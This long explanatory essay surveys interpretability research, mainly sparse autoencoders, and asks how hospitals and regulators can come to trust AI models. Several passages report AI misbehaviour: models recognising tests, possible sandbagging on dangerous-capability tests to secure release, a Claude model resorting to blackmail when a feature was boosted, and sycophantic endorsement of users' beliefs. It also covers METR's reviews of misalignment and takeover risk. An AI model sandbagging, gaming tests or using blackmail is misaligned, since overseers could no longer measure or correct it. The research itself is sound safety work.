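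Many uses of language models end in a narrow decision, though, and her advice applies better there. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example uses its language model only to fill in a form with ten yes-or-no items, such as chest pain and rapid weight loss. The hospital then uses a published points score to decide which patients are urgent. A doctor can check each item against the letter and add up the points herself. If the model gets each item right 98 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will fill in the whole form correctly for only about 82 per cent of letters (0.98¹⁰). The form will also leave out anything it has no box for. But a doctor can find both kinds of mistake by reading the letter, which she couldn't do with a mislabelled feature.

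### Behaviour and higher-level patterns

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Hiscott object to explaining large models part by part. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare AI models with other complex systems, such as the weather and the brain, whose behaviour emerges from a vast number of interacting parts. Meteorologists can forecast a storm without following individual molecules. An account of a language model that is short enough for a person to understand must leave out most of what the model's billions of parameters do.

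Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, starting with the model's behaviour and properties spread across the whole network. One such method is representation engineering, in which researchers look for directions that track properties such as honesty, much like the contrast vectors in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 study. Hendrycks and Hiscott are willing to look inside a model, but they doubt that cataloguing its small parts will ever explain the whole. This doubt is a serious problem for enumerative safety, the hope of listing every feature, but much less of one for an auditor who only needs a lead to test.

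Most stakeholders would encounter the study of behaviour as test results, and the number of cases tested limits what these can show. Suppose the hospital tries its model on 300 letters and finds no dangerous errors. A model that made such an error on 1 per cent of letters would pass that test about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the hospital can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, it would need to test about 30,000 letters without a dangerous error. Both calculations assume that the test letters resemble later ones and that the model treats both the same way.

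Safety scores also depend on how a test is designed. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic wrote that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. Making a question multiple-choice or reordering the answer options can change the score. A test that counts refusals gives a high score to a model that declines every conversation about suicide, even though the model has failed to direct anyone to help.

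The main reply to Hendrycks and Hiscott is that behaviour can mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's concern that a model could also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, perhaps to improve its chances of being released.

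Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reason about how they are being tested. To the researchers' surprise, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use. A customer could therefore use such scores to choose between two models, but not to predict how often the chosen one will misbehave.

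OpenAI also monitors models in real use and has AI agents try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring avoids the artificial setting of a test, but it can't show in advance what a new model will do. Looking inside a model might show whether it treats a test as real, so critics who would base trust on behaviour may still need some interpretability to judge how reliable their tests are.

### Certification instead of explanation

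Afroogh and colleagues, a group of nearly 50 researchers from universities and technology companies, think the mistake is to explain opaque models to users at all. Their target is explainable AI, or XAI, by which they mean explanations that somebody adds to an opaque model afterwards to win users' trust. They say it depends on five false assumptions:

1. Explanations of the algorithm are always necessary or helpful for trust.
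2. AI systems reason in ways similar to human reasoning.
3. Knowledge, in people and in AI, comes largely from computing over data.
4. An AI system can form reliable knowledge on its own, without continual checking by people.
5. Explanations lead users to trust a system as much as they should.

Critics of the idea that trust needs explanations cite studies in which people's acceptance of AI decisions depended on other things, such as the task's difficulty and whether people could change the result. They also point out that models rely on statistical patterns, which may have no counterpart in human thought, so an explanation in familiar terms could be easy to follow but wrong. They note that people get much of their knowledge from one another, and that scientists test theirs through peer review and replication.

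The claims about trust and human-like reasoning are the most relevant to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because a doctor who reads the label "chest pain" may assume that the model uses the concept the way she does. The two assumptions about knowledge matter less, because a researcher can train an SAE without accepting either, and Peng and colleagues want people to test any hypothesis they draw from an SAE.

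Afroogh and colleagues also make a logical argument similar to Rudin's. Let M₁ be the opaque model and M₂ the model that explains it. If M₂ matches M₁ completely and faithfully, M₁ is no longer opaque and needs no explanation. If M₂ falls short, explaining how it relates to M₁ requires a third model, M₃. If M₃ also falls short, a fourth is needed, and so on without end.

An SAE is a second model in roughly this sense, and it reconstructs the language model's activations imperfectly. But this doesn't lead to an endless series of models, because a researcher can measure M₂'s error, or remove a feature and see whether M₁'s output changes, without building M₃. Even a perfect SAE would still be needed, because it would only translate the language model's activations, and people couldn't read them without it. The argument does show that no one should mistake a partial explanation for a complete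 one.

Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts in each field test what AI systems produce and certify the systems that perform well, as a substitute for explanation. They model this on medicine, where doctors have used acetaminophen (paracetamol) safely for decades without fully understanding how it works, and patients rely on prescriptions because they trust the doctor. The proposal includes standard tests for each field, panels of experts who set their own criteria, and records of accuracy in different settings. For AI agents that use tools and call on one another, the group wants logs that nobody can secretly alter and rules enforced while the agents run. Developers would still use interpretability research to find faults, but would not present the results to users as reasons for a decision.

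The comparison with medicine has limits. A supplier can replace a language model with a new version at any time, whereas paracetamol stays the same drug from year to year. A model, unlike a drug, may also recognise that it is being tested. If experts have to approve every output, the hospital saves little time. If they instead certify the model from a sample of outputs, their check has the same statistical limits as any other test.

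### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, the research group that has tested Claude models, has tried to check a developer's whole safety argument from outside. In its *Risk Report* (2026), which covered several dangers, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. It argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. It also argued that they were very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed misalignment that affected all their behaviour. To support this, it cited its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it had trained the current models, and its assessment of their alignment.

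Four lines of evidence are much stronger than one if they are independent. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a model has a hidden misalignment, and each line halves the odds. Four independent lines reduce the odds to 1 to 16, a probability of about 6 per cent. If all four depend on the same doubtful assumption and so count as one, the odds fall only to 1 to 2, a probability of about 33 per cent. Test recognition could be such a shared weakness, since it affects assessments of earlier models as well as current ones. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that test recognition may be more common than it believes.

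In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewing for METR, gave their best guess that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to its efforts to train the models to behave well. This reassurance will not hold as models become more capable.

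Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A hospital or regulator who read only the public version would therefore have had a higher opinion of the monitoring than they did.

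The review was "relatively lightweight", and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept all their conclusions. Outsiders still can't tell whether a company has used a veto to suppress a worse review, though the severity of the published criticisms reduces that worry here.

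METR had more access for a later review, which covered the risk that AI will take over AI research and speed it up beyond control. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but added that the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. This time Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could reveal that it had done so. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report that METR analysed about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed staff, but that redactions limited what it could publish about its more detailed estimates. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

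Outside criticism of this kind can have an effect. After reviewing Anthropic's February report on the same danger, METR (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion, and expected it to update the published version. But even a well-funded reviewer with full access would lack agreed standards. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. An accountant auditing a company's books has standard claims to check and settled ways to measure them, but AI companies don't make standard claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control.

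### Trust in the people responsible

Someone can accept every finding in a review like METR's and still distrust the company. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) explain why this might be reasonable. They see trust as a moral relationship in which the person who becomes vulnerable can expect honesty, commitment, responsiveness and respect in return. The people who build, sell and use a model have these duties, and treating the model itself as the thing to trust can hide who is responsible. They reject the idea, which they find in the European Union's framework for trustworthy AI, that engineers can design trust into a system and officials can certify it.

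One proposal draws on Ubuntu, an African philosophy that sees people as formed by their relationships with others, for four principles: concern for the community, respect for others, integrity, and openness about design. Developers would work with the affected communities long-term and throughout development, and would record whom they consulted and how they used what they heard. A company that only fills in a fairness checklist can claim to be ethical without giving those communities any more say.

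Amugongo and colleagues do not dismiss explanations. They discuss Cornelius Ewuoso's work on opaque AI in medicine, which identifies three gaps: information doesn't pass properly between the AI, the doctor and the patient, nobody is clearly responsible for a mistake, and the patient can't make an informed decision. Readable features might improve the flow of information and help the patient decide, but they can't settle who must answer to a patient whose urgent referral the model marked as routine. The hospital has to name someone with the duty to investigate and the power to put things right.

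Distrust of a system's purpose is harder still to remove. In a 2025 study of predictive policing, which uses software to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them, explanations could not remove people's distrust of the system's purpose. If a resident thinks the police should not make such forecasts at all, an accurate account of how the software makes them may only confirm her objection. Amugongo and colleagues say that people who have suffered surveillance or discrimination can be right to distrust AI systems, even ones that meet every formal standard. Suppliers misunderstand this distrust if they treat it as ignorance that a better display would correct.

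Good relationships are not enough either, because a supplier could consult patients for years, answer every complaint politely and still sell the hospital a poor model. The patients' trust would then be unwarranted in Jacovi and Miller's sense. The approach also fits a hospital or a school better than a general chatbot used all over the world, since it is unclear how a company would build a long relationship with everyone the chatbot affects.

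Integrity includes honesty about what interpretability has achieved. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues warn that people have presented the field's modest progress to lawmakers as a solution to the problem of opacity. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, told a committee of Britain's House of Lords that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem. At that time, researchers had published SAE results only for very small models.

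## Do the features match what the model computes?

Later results come closer to resolving the black box problem only if SAE features correspond to something the language model itself uses. This is the first point on which the four views differ. Amodei's scan depends on it most, and an auditor who tests every lead depends on it less. Researchers who prefer probes or neurons think other methods get closer to what the model computes, and critics who rely on testing or accountability may not need to know whether the features match.

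No one has a list of a model's true concepts to check an SAE's features against. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in March 2025 that it was unclear whether models even have a set of true concepts. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, such as whether the features help with a practical task or whether a second SAE finds the same ones.

### Detecting a known concept

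If SAEs extract the concepts a model uses, a classifier built from a few features should do well, especially when the training data are poor. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no tasks such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a tweet is happy. Their SAE classifiers used the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the yes and no examples. The baselines were five standard methods applied to the model's raw activations.

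The team tested whether SAE probes would help someone who has to choose a method before seeing the final test. They picked the method that did best on validation data, scored it on separate test data, and repeated this without SAE probes. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Adding an option can lower the score because the method that does best on validation data isn't always the best on new data.

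SAE probes had no meaningful advantage on average when the researchers made the conditions harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, or flipping up to half of the training answers at random. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language, ordinary logistic regression often did better. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same work, the researchers say they "really wanted SAEs to win", but each promising result disappeared once they found a stronger simple method.

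One reason for these results is that an SAE can lose information but can't add any, because its encoder works only from the activation, as Peng and colleagues point out. Two texts with different activations can get the same features. In the earlier two-number example, feature 3 has the direction (0.6, 0.8). A TopK SAE that keeps only this feature gives it a strength of 2.0 for both (1.2, 1.6) and (1.28, 1.54), so it rebuilds both activations as (1.2, 1.6).

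Suppose the small difference between those two activations marks a harmful request. A probe that computes 0.8 times the first number minus 0.6 times the second outputs 0 for one activation and 0.1 for the other, so it distinguishes them. It outputs 0 for both rebuilt activations.

Losing information can still help a classifier if that information would have misled it. Smith and colleagues hoped this would happen when recognising harmful requests to a chatbot. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks, and tested them on other datasets with new jailbreaks. The test also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

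An ordinary linear probe scored about 0.999 on the new prompts. The score is the chance that the probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did worse than the linear probe on new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

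Smith and colleagues also measured the lost information directly, by training linear probes on activations rebuilt by the SAEs. With Google's published SAEs, the probes' score dropped by only 0.002 on prompts like those in training, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The second figure would matter most to a hospital or a chatbot company, because its users will keep sending unfamiliar prompts. After these and similar results elsewhere, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it.

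### Was it a fair test?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied that a perfect SAE might fail this test too. He thinks the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, rather than whether the SAE found the right concepts. He thinks a fairer test would let a person read the labels and discard the misleading features before building the classifier.

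Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their labels were to each of three tasks where SAE probes generalised badly. For a task about the phrase "living room", the model ranked a feature for living rooms first and one for scientific equipment last. Dropping the lower-ranked features improved the score by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on another, but all eight seemed necessary for the third.

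Another reply is that a model's concept may differ slightly from the one people test for. An SAE could correctly find the model's concept of harm and still do badly on a dataset that follows the researchers' concept. Understanding the model's concept would help researchers predict what the model does, even if it didn't make the model behave as they would like.

One of the DeepMind researchers answered that people need to detect harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes can detect it and SAEs can't. This is a good reason not to use an SAE feature as a detector, but weaker evidence about whether features match what the model computes, because, as Smith and colleagues say, the model may have no single concept of harmful intent. In that case, even an ideal SAE would have no feature for it.

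The SAE also revealed a flaw in the data, a benefit that the scores don't measure. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team corrected the data, which also helped the linear probe that then beat the SAE. This fits Peng and colleagues' view that SAEs are better for discovering concepts than for acting on known ones. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset faults without using an SAE, by reading the texts on which an ordinary probe scored highest.

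### Steering depends on the labels

SAEs also did poorly in the best-known comparison of steering methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the labels of existing SAE features, so each one had a feature that was supposed to represent it. The rival methods learned each concept from 144 short examples written by language models.

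A language model then rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 on whether they included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 3 ÷ (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, so a fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge scores zero if the instruction was to give a recipe.

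Asking for a concept in the prompt was the best way to get the model to include it, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than contrast vectors, both at this task and at detecting concepts. A contrast vector is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it.

The labels may have caused much of the trouble. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) replaced the automatic labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, with the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. It matched features to the tags they predicted best and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several forums, steering then worked about as well as the fine-tuning method in *AxBench*, though prompting was still better.

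This result only partly supports SAEs. It shows that some features have strong and predictable effects, but Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most 50 matches per forum from an SAE with about 131,000 features, and a feature picked at random may not have such effects. The forum tags were also simpler than the old labels, which improved the results of prompting too. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "*controlled* damage" to the model, and think it is more useful for checking labels than for running a product. For example, a "baseball" label passes two different tests if the feature is active on posts about baseball and turning it up makes the model write about baseball.

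### A classifier in commercial use

At least one company uses an SAE classifier in a product. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a system that looks for personal information in text handled by the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer, so that Rakuten can filter it out. Goodfire says that SAE probes trained on synthetic data worked much better on real data than other probes, an advantage that DeepMind looked for and didn't find.

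Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. It also claims on a marketing page that the SAE probes cost 15 to 500 times less than having a language model check the text, with similar accuracy. Ordinary probes are cheap too, so that saving is not evidence for SAEs in particular. The notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast interview with two of Goodfire's staff, list personal information among the tasks where SAE features sometimes do worse than classifiers trained on raw activations. An independent group would need to repeat the comparison on similar data.

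### Trained SAEs against partly random ones

A feature that works could still owe its success to chance, because an SAE has tens of thousands of features and some of them will match almost any concept. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how well SAEs score when part of them can't learn. They trained ordinary SAEs on the small model Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features each, along with three handicapped versions:

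- In the frozen decoder version, every feature has a random direction that never changes. Training can adjust only when the feature is active.
- In the frozen encoder version, the weights that detect each feature stay random. Training can adjust the feature's threshold and direction.
- In the soft-frozen version, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.

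The handicapped SAEs nearly matched the trained ones on two standard tests, where guessing would score 0.5. They scored 0.87 against the trained SAEs' 0.90 on interpretability, which measures how well a label predicts whether a feature is active, and 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, which uses the single best feature to detect a concept.

They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. This tests whether an edit can change one fact about a subject without changing the others, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still having Parisians speak French.

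No handicapped version did well at everything. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing, while the soft-frozen version scored 0.73 on editing and 0.66 on probing. Fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on editing, and all 30 on how accurately they rebuilt activations.

The handicapped SAEs are also less random than they sound, since each has a part that training can adjust freely or within limits. Even under the soft-frozen limit, a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and still have a similarity of 0.6 with something it has learned, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, but the probing score only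 from 0.66 to 0.64.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". A supplier who reports an interpretability score of 0.9 to a buyer or regulator hasn't shown that the features match what the model computes, because a partly random SAE can score nearly as high.

Their second experiment used artificial activations, so they knew which directions the SAEs should find. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. Some directions appeared often and others rarely, as concepts do in real text. They then trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 features and about 20 active at a time. All four explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them common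 ones.

When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, so the task was possible, but another design, BatchTopK, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs for Claude explained at least 65 per cent of the variance, and this experiment shows that SAEs can explain that much and still give a very incomplete list of concepts. It doesn't show that their list was that incomplete, because the artificial directions, unlike real concepts, appeared independently of one another. Still, an auditor looking for a rare but dangerous tendency should worry that SAEs learn common concepts first.

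A better test is to change one thing in the input and check whether the features matched to it switch on and off as they should. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) does this for image models with pairs of pictures, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. Of the measures tried in the paper, only its own two reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. A hospital could do something similar by adding one symptom to a referral letter and watching which features change.

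### Different runs, different features

Training an SAE starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. Korznikov and colleagues cite a study by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn different features. Korznikov and colleagues also found that after 5 per cent of its training, one SAE already explained 80 per cent of the variance, close to its final 86 per cent, but most of its feature directions had barely moved from their random starting points. This suggests that different seeds may lead to different features because a feature's final direction depends a good deal on its starting direction.

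Suppose a model reads many texts about British and American courts. One SAE might learn a feature for British law and another for American law, while a second SAE might learn features for courts, Britain and America. Both could rebuild the activations well, and neither list of features would be wrong. But an auditor with the first SAE would see "British law" on her list and might think to test it, while an auditor with the second would not. Other researchers cited by Korznikov and colleagues conclude that SAEs don't find "canonical" units, meaning a single correct set of parts for a model's activations.

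Feature splitting is a related problem, in which one concept is spread across several features. In an example from Klotz and colleagues, one feature responds to stripes and another to a bird's belly, and only the two together identify a striped belly. In the hospital, an SAE might have separate features for chest pain at rest and chest pain during exercise. Someone who removed one and saw no change in the model's advice could wrongly conclude that the model ignores chest pain.

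In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate where a more specific one is active. For instance, a maths feature might activate on geometry and arithmetic but not on algebra, because algebra has its own feature. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose an algebra text has the activation (1, 1), where the first number stands for maths in general and the second for algebra. Separate features for the two would each have a strength of 1, for a total of 2. A single algebra feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) can reconstruct the same activation at a strength of about 1.41, so it has a lower penalty. The algebra feature then represents the maths part as well, and the maths feature stays off.

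Absorption would be hard for a doctor to notice. If a feature for penicillin allergy absorbs part of a feature for allergies, the panel may not show "allergy" for patients who are allergic to penicillin. She would have to know about the narrower feature to understand why. Smith and colleagues think a newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, has made substantial progress in reducing absorption. It learns nested sets of features, so that a small set has to work without the detail that larger sets add.

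### Features that miss their own concept

Templeton and colleagues found it hard to measure a feature's sensitivity, which is how often it is active when its concept is present. Tian, Tian and Hu measured sensitivity for an SAE with a million features on Gemma 2 2B in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). They showed a language model 15 passages on which a feature was active and had it write ten similar ones. Sensitivity was the share of new passages on which the feature was active. They left out the feature's label so that a badly written label couldn't lower a good feature's score.

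Most features did well, but of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. These failures were not due to the passages, since human raters couldn't tell 79 per cent of the passages that failed to activate a feature from ones that did, compared with 83 per cent for genuine examples.

About 6 per cent of these apparently clear features failed to activate on at least half of the texts where they should have. The true figure for the whole SAE could be higher, because Tian and colleagues could study only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled. They left out features that were rarely active or that stopped activating when the passages were shortened. They also found that wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity.

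Rewording a text can also stop a feature from activating. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features in TopK SAEs on GPT-2 stayed active when a text was paraphrased. Common features nearly always did. Rare ones, which they defined as active on between 0.5 and 5 per cent of activations, stayed active about 65 per cent of the time when the SAE kept 32 features per token, and 50 per cent when it kept 128. The total number of features (the SAE's width) made little difference, which suggests that width alone may not explain the decline that Tian and colleagues saw.

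Keeping more features makes them less reliable, because the extra places often go to features that only just qualify. Suppose an SAE keeps the 128 highest scores, and the 128th is 1.005 while the 129th is 1.000. A small change in wording can reverse their order and remove a feature from the list even though its score has barely changed. The gap at the cutoff was this small in 54 per cent of the texts when the SAE kept 128 features, compared with 10 per cent when it kept 32. The features closest to the cutoff dropped out after 94 per cent of paraphrases, and those furthest from it after fewer than 1 per cent.

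Huang and colleagues then trained SAEs to keep a feature above the features ranked just below it when the wording changes. This raised the sensitivity of rare features by nearly 9 percentage points, with little effect on reconstruction. As a simpler precaution, a hospital could display only features well above the cutoff. The panel would omit some rare features, but two letters with the same meaning would be more likely to produce the same list.

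### How reliable are the measurements?

The tests behind all these comparisons can themselves be faulty. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. He ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's random seed, so any difference in the scores was noise. Some tests gave nearly the same score each time, but scores on one setting of the Targeted Probe Perturbation test varied by 23 per cent of their average.

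At some settings, an SAE's scores on that test and on another called Spurious Correlation Removal fell the longer it trained. Chanin recommends using neither. He also compared four SAEs that differed in only one setting, training each three times. Only 7 of 34 measures could distinguish the four with any confidence. On several others, a different SAE scored highest each time, so someone who ran such a test once could pick a winner by luck.

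The most reliable test came from Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks, so their negative result is better supported than many claims that one SAE design beats another. The older probing test that Korznikov and colleagues used is noisier. Chanin estimates that two single scores on it need to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. He measured this at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, though on a different SAE. The gap between the trained and partly random SAEs was 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise, but the two kinds of SAE may look alike on this test partly because it is too noisy to detect a difference.

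A high interpretability score is also weak evidence that turning a feature up will have the expected effect. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and ranked them by interpretability and by how well they steered the model. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means that in about 65 per cent of pairs, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

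The team then selected the features that most changed the model's next-token probabilities. These steered the model much better, but among them the link between interpretability and steering disappeared. A hospital that wanted doctors to adjust a model with labelled sliders, as Metzger and colleagues suggest, would therefore have to test what each slider does, not just choose the features with the clearest labels.

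### What a label can tell a doctor

Suppose the hospital tries the feature "chest pain" on 100 of its own referral letters, 40 of which mention chest pain. The feature is active on 30 of those 40 and on 2 of the other 60. When the label appears on the panel, the letter mentions chest pain 94 per cent of the time (30 out of 32). When it doesn't appear, 15 per cent of the letters still mention chest pain (10 out of 68). A doctor can reasonably treat the label as a sign that the letter mentions chest pain, but she shouldn't assume the symptom is absent from the letter when the label is missing.

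The supplier could publish both figures for every label on the panel, measured on letters not used in writing the labels. It could also report how accurately an ordinary probe detects the same symptoms. The probe would probably be more accurate. The SAE is more likely to be worth using if it reveals a feature nobody thought to put on the panel, such as one for the referring clinic's name that is active mainly on letters the model marks as routine.

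Even a feature that is active on exactly the right letters doesn't show that the chest pain affected the model's advice.

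## Does knowing the features explain a decision?

Suppose the hospital's panel shows "chest pain" beside a letter that the model has marked urgent. A doctor might take that to mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence:

1. The feature is active on this letter. Running the SAE on the model's activations is enough to show this.
2. The feature carries information about chest pain. Someone has to compare letters with and without the symptom, as in the trial on 100 letters.
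3. The feature changes the output. Someone has to alter it inside the model and see whether the advice, or its probability, changes too.
4. The feature is the reason the model answered "urgent" and not "routine". Someone has to compare those two answers, and look for other causes that would have led to "urgent" anyway.

### Active features that change nothing

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic described asking a model for the colour of grass. Two features were active on the same token, in similar layers. Both had been strongest on texts about the colour green and made green-related words more likely. When the researchers suppressed one, the answer changed from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

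The two features fed into different later features. The one that was active on the grass question without affecting the answer was connected to features for hex codes, which stand for colours on web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, suppressing that feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five lookalike features. Only one feature in each group changed the answer to a given prompt, and they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely they were to do so. A perfect ranking would score 0, and guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions and 0.355 with a list of the later features that each feature feeds into. The researchers made the groups hard on purpose, but an auditor can face the same problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 had several features related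 to desperation, but only one made it resort to blackmail in a test when the researchers turned it up.

Researchers usually pick out features by how closely their activity tracks a behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compares such rankings with the effects of removing the features. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish", at a probability of 0.349. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed that probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been reducing the probability of the correct answer.

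They chose this example after seeing the results, but the pattern held across four pairs of models and SAEs. When removing a feature had an effect, an ordinary probe predicted its direction correctly in only 17 to 35 per cent of cases. This is worse than chance, perhaps partly because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change for a feature that was active only on earlier tokens. Predictions from the model's gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the activation, were correct in 91 to 97 per cent of cases.

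More data of the same kind may not help the probe, because ordinary texts show how the output responds only to the activation changes those texts happen to produce. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the second is zero in every recorded text. One model's output equals the first number, and another's equals the first number plus five times the second. The two models give identical outputs on every recorded text. If a researcher adds 1 to the second number, the first model's output stays the same and the other's rises by 5. Correlations calculated from the recorded texts could not predict which would happen, but the gradient could, because it is calculated from the model's own arithmetic.

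Researchers can also work out part of a feature's effect from the weights. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) looked for features whose directions promote a coherent group of next tokens, such as "frozen", "chilled" and "ice". About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models qualified. They removed 100 such features per layer in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared each with a feature of the same size that had no coherent group. The qualifying feature affected its top token more in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs. A feature that doesn't qualify may still do something important, such as change which earlier tokens the next layer draws on, but a label based on the texts where it is active wouldn't reveal that.

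### Tracing a bad answer to its features

OpenAI's persona study began with the features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning. This approach requires two versions of a model and may miss the features that matter. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a method that finds candidate features using one model.

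The direct way to measure a feature's effect is to set it to its average value, run the model again, and see how much less likely the answer becomes. That takes one run per feature, and their SAE has about 2 million. They therefore estimate the effect of every feature from the gradient:

effect ≈ −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d).

Here a is the activation, ā is its average over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The gradient g shows how the loss on the answer, which falls as the answer becomes more likely, changes with the activation. Suppose g · d is −0.2 and the activation is 3 units above average along d. The estimated effect is 0.6, so returning the feature to its average would multiply the answer's probability by about 0.55 (e^−0.6). The estimate is zero if the feature is at its average or if changing it doesn't affect the loss.

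Dupre la Tour and Mossing then make the same estimate for a different answer to the same prompt and subtract it. The difference shows which features favoured the bad answer over the good one. This comparison is needed to explain why the model gave one answer rather than the other. They used 35 pairs of answers from a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

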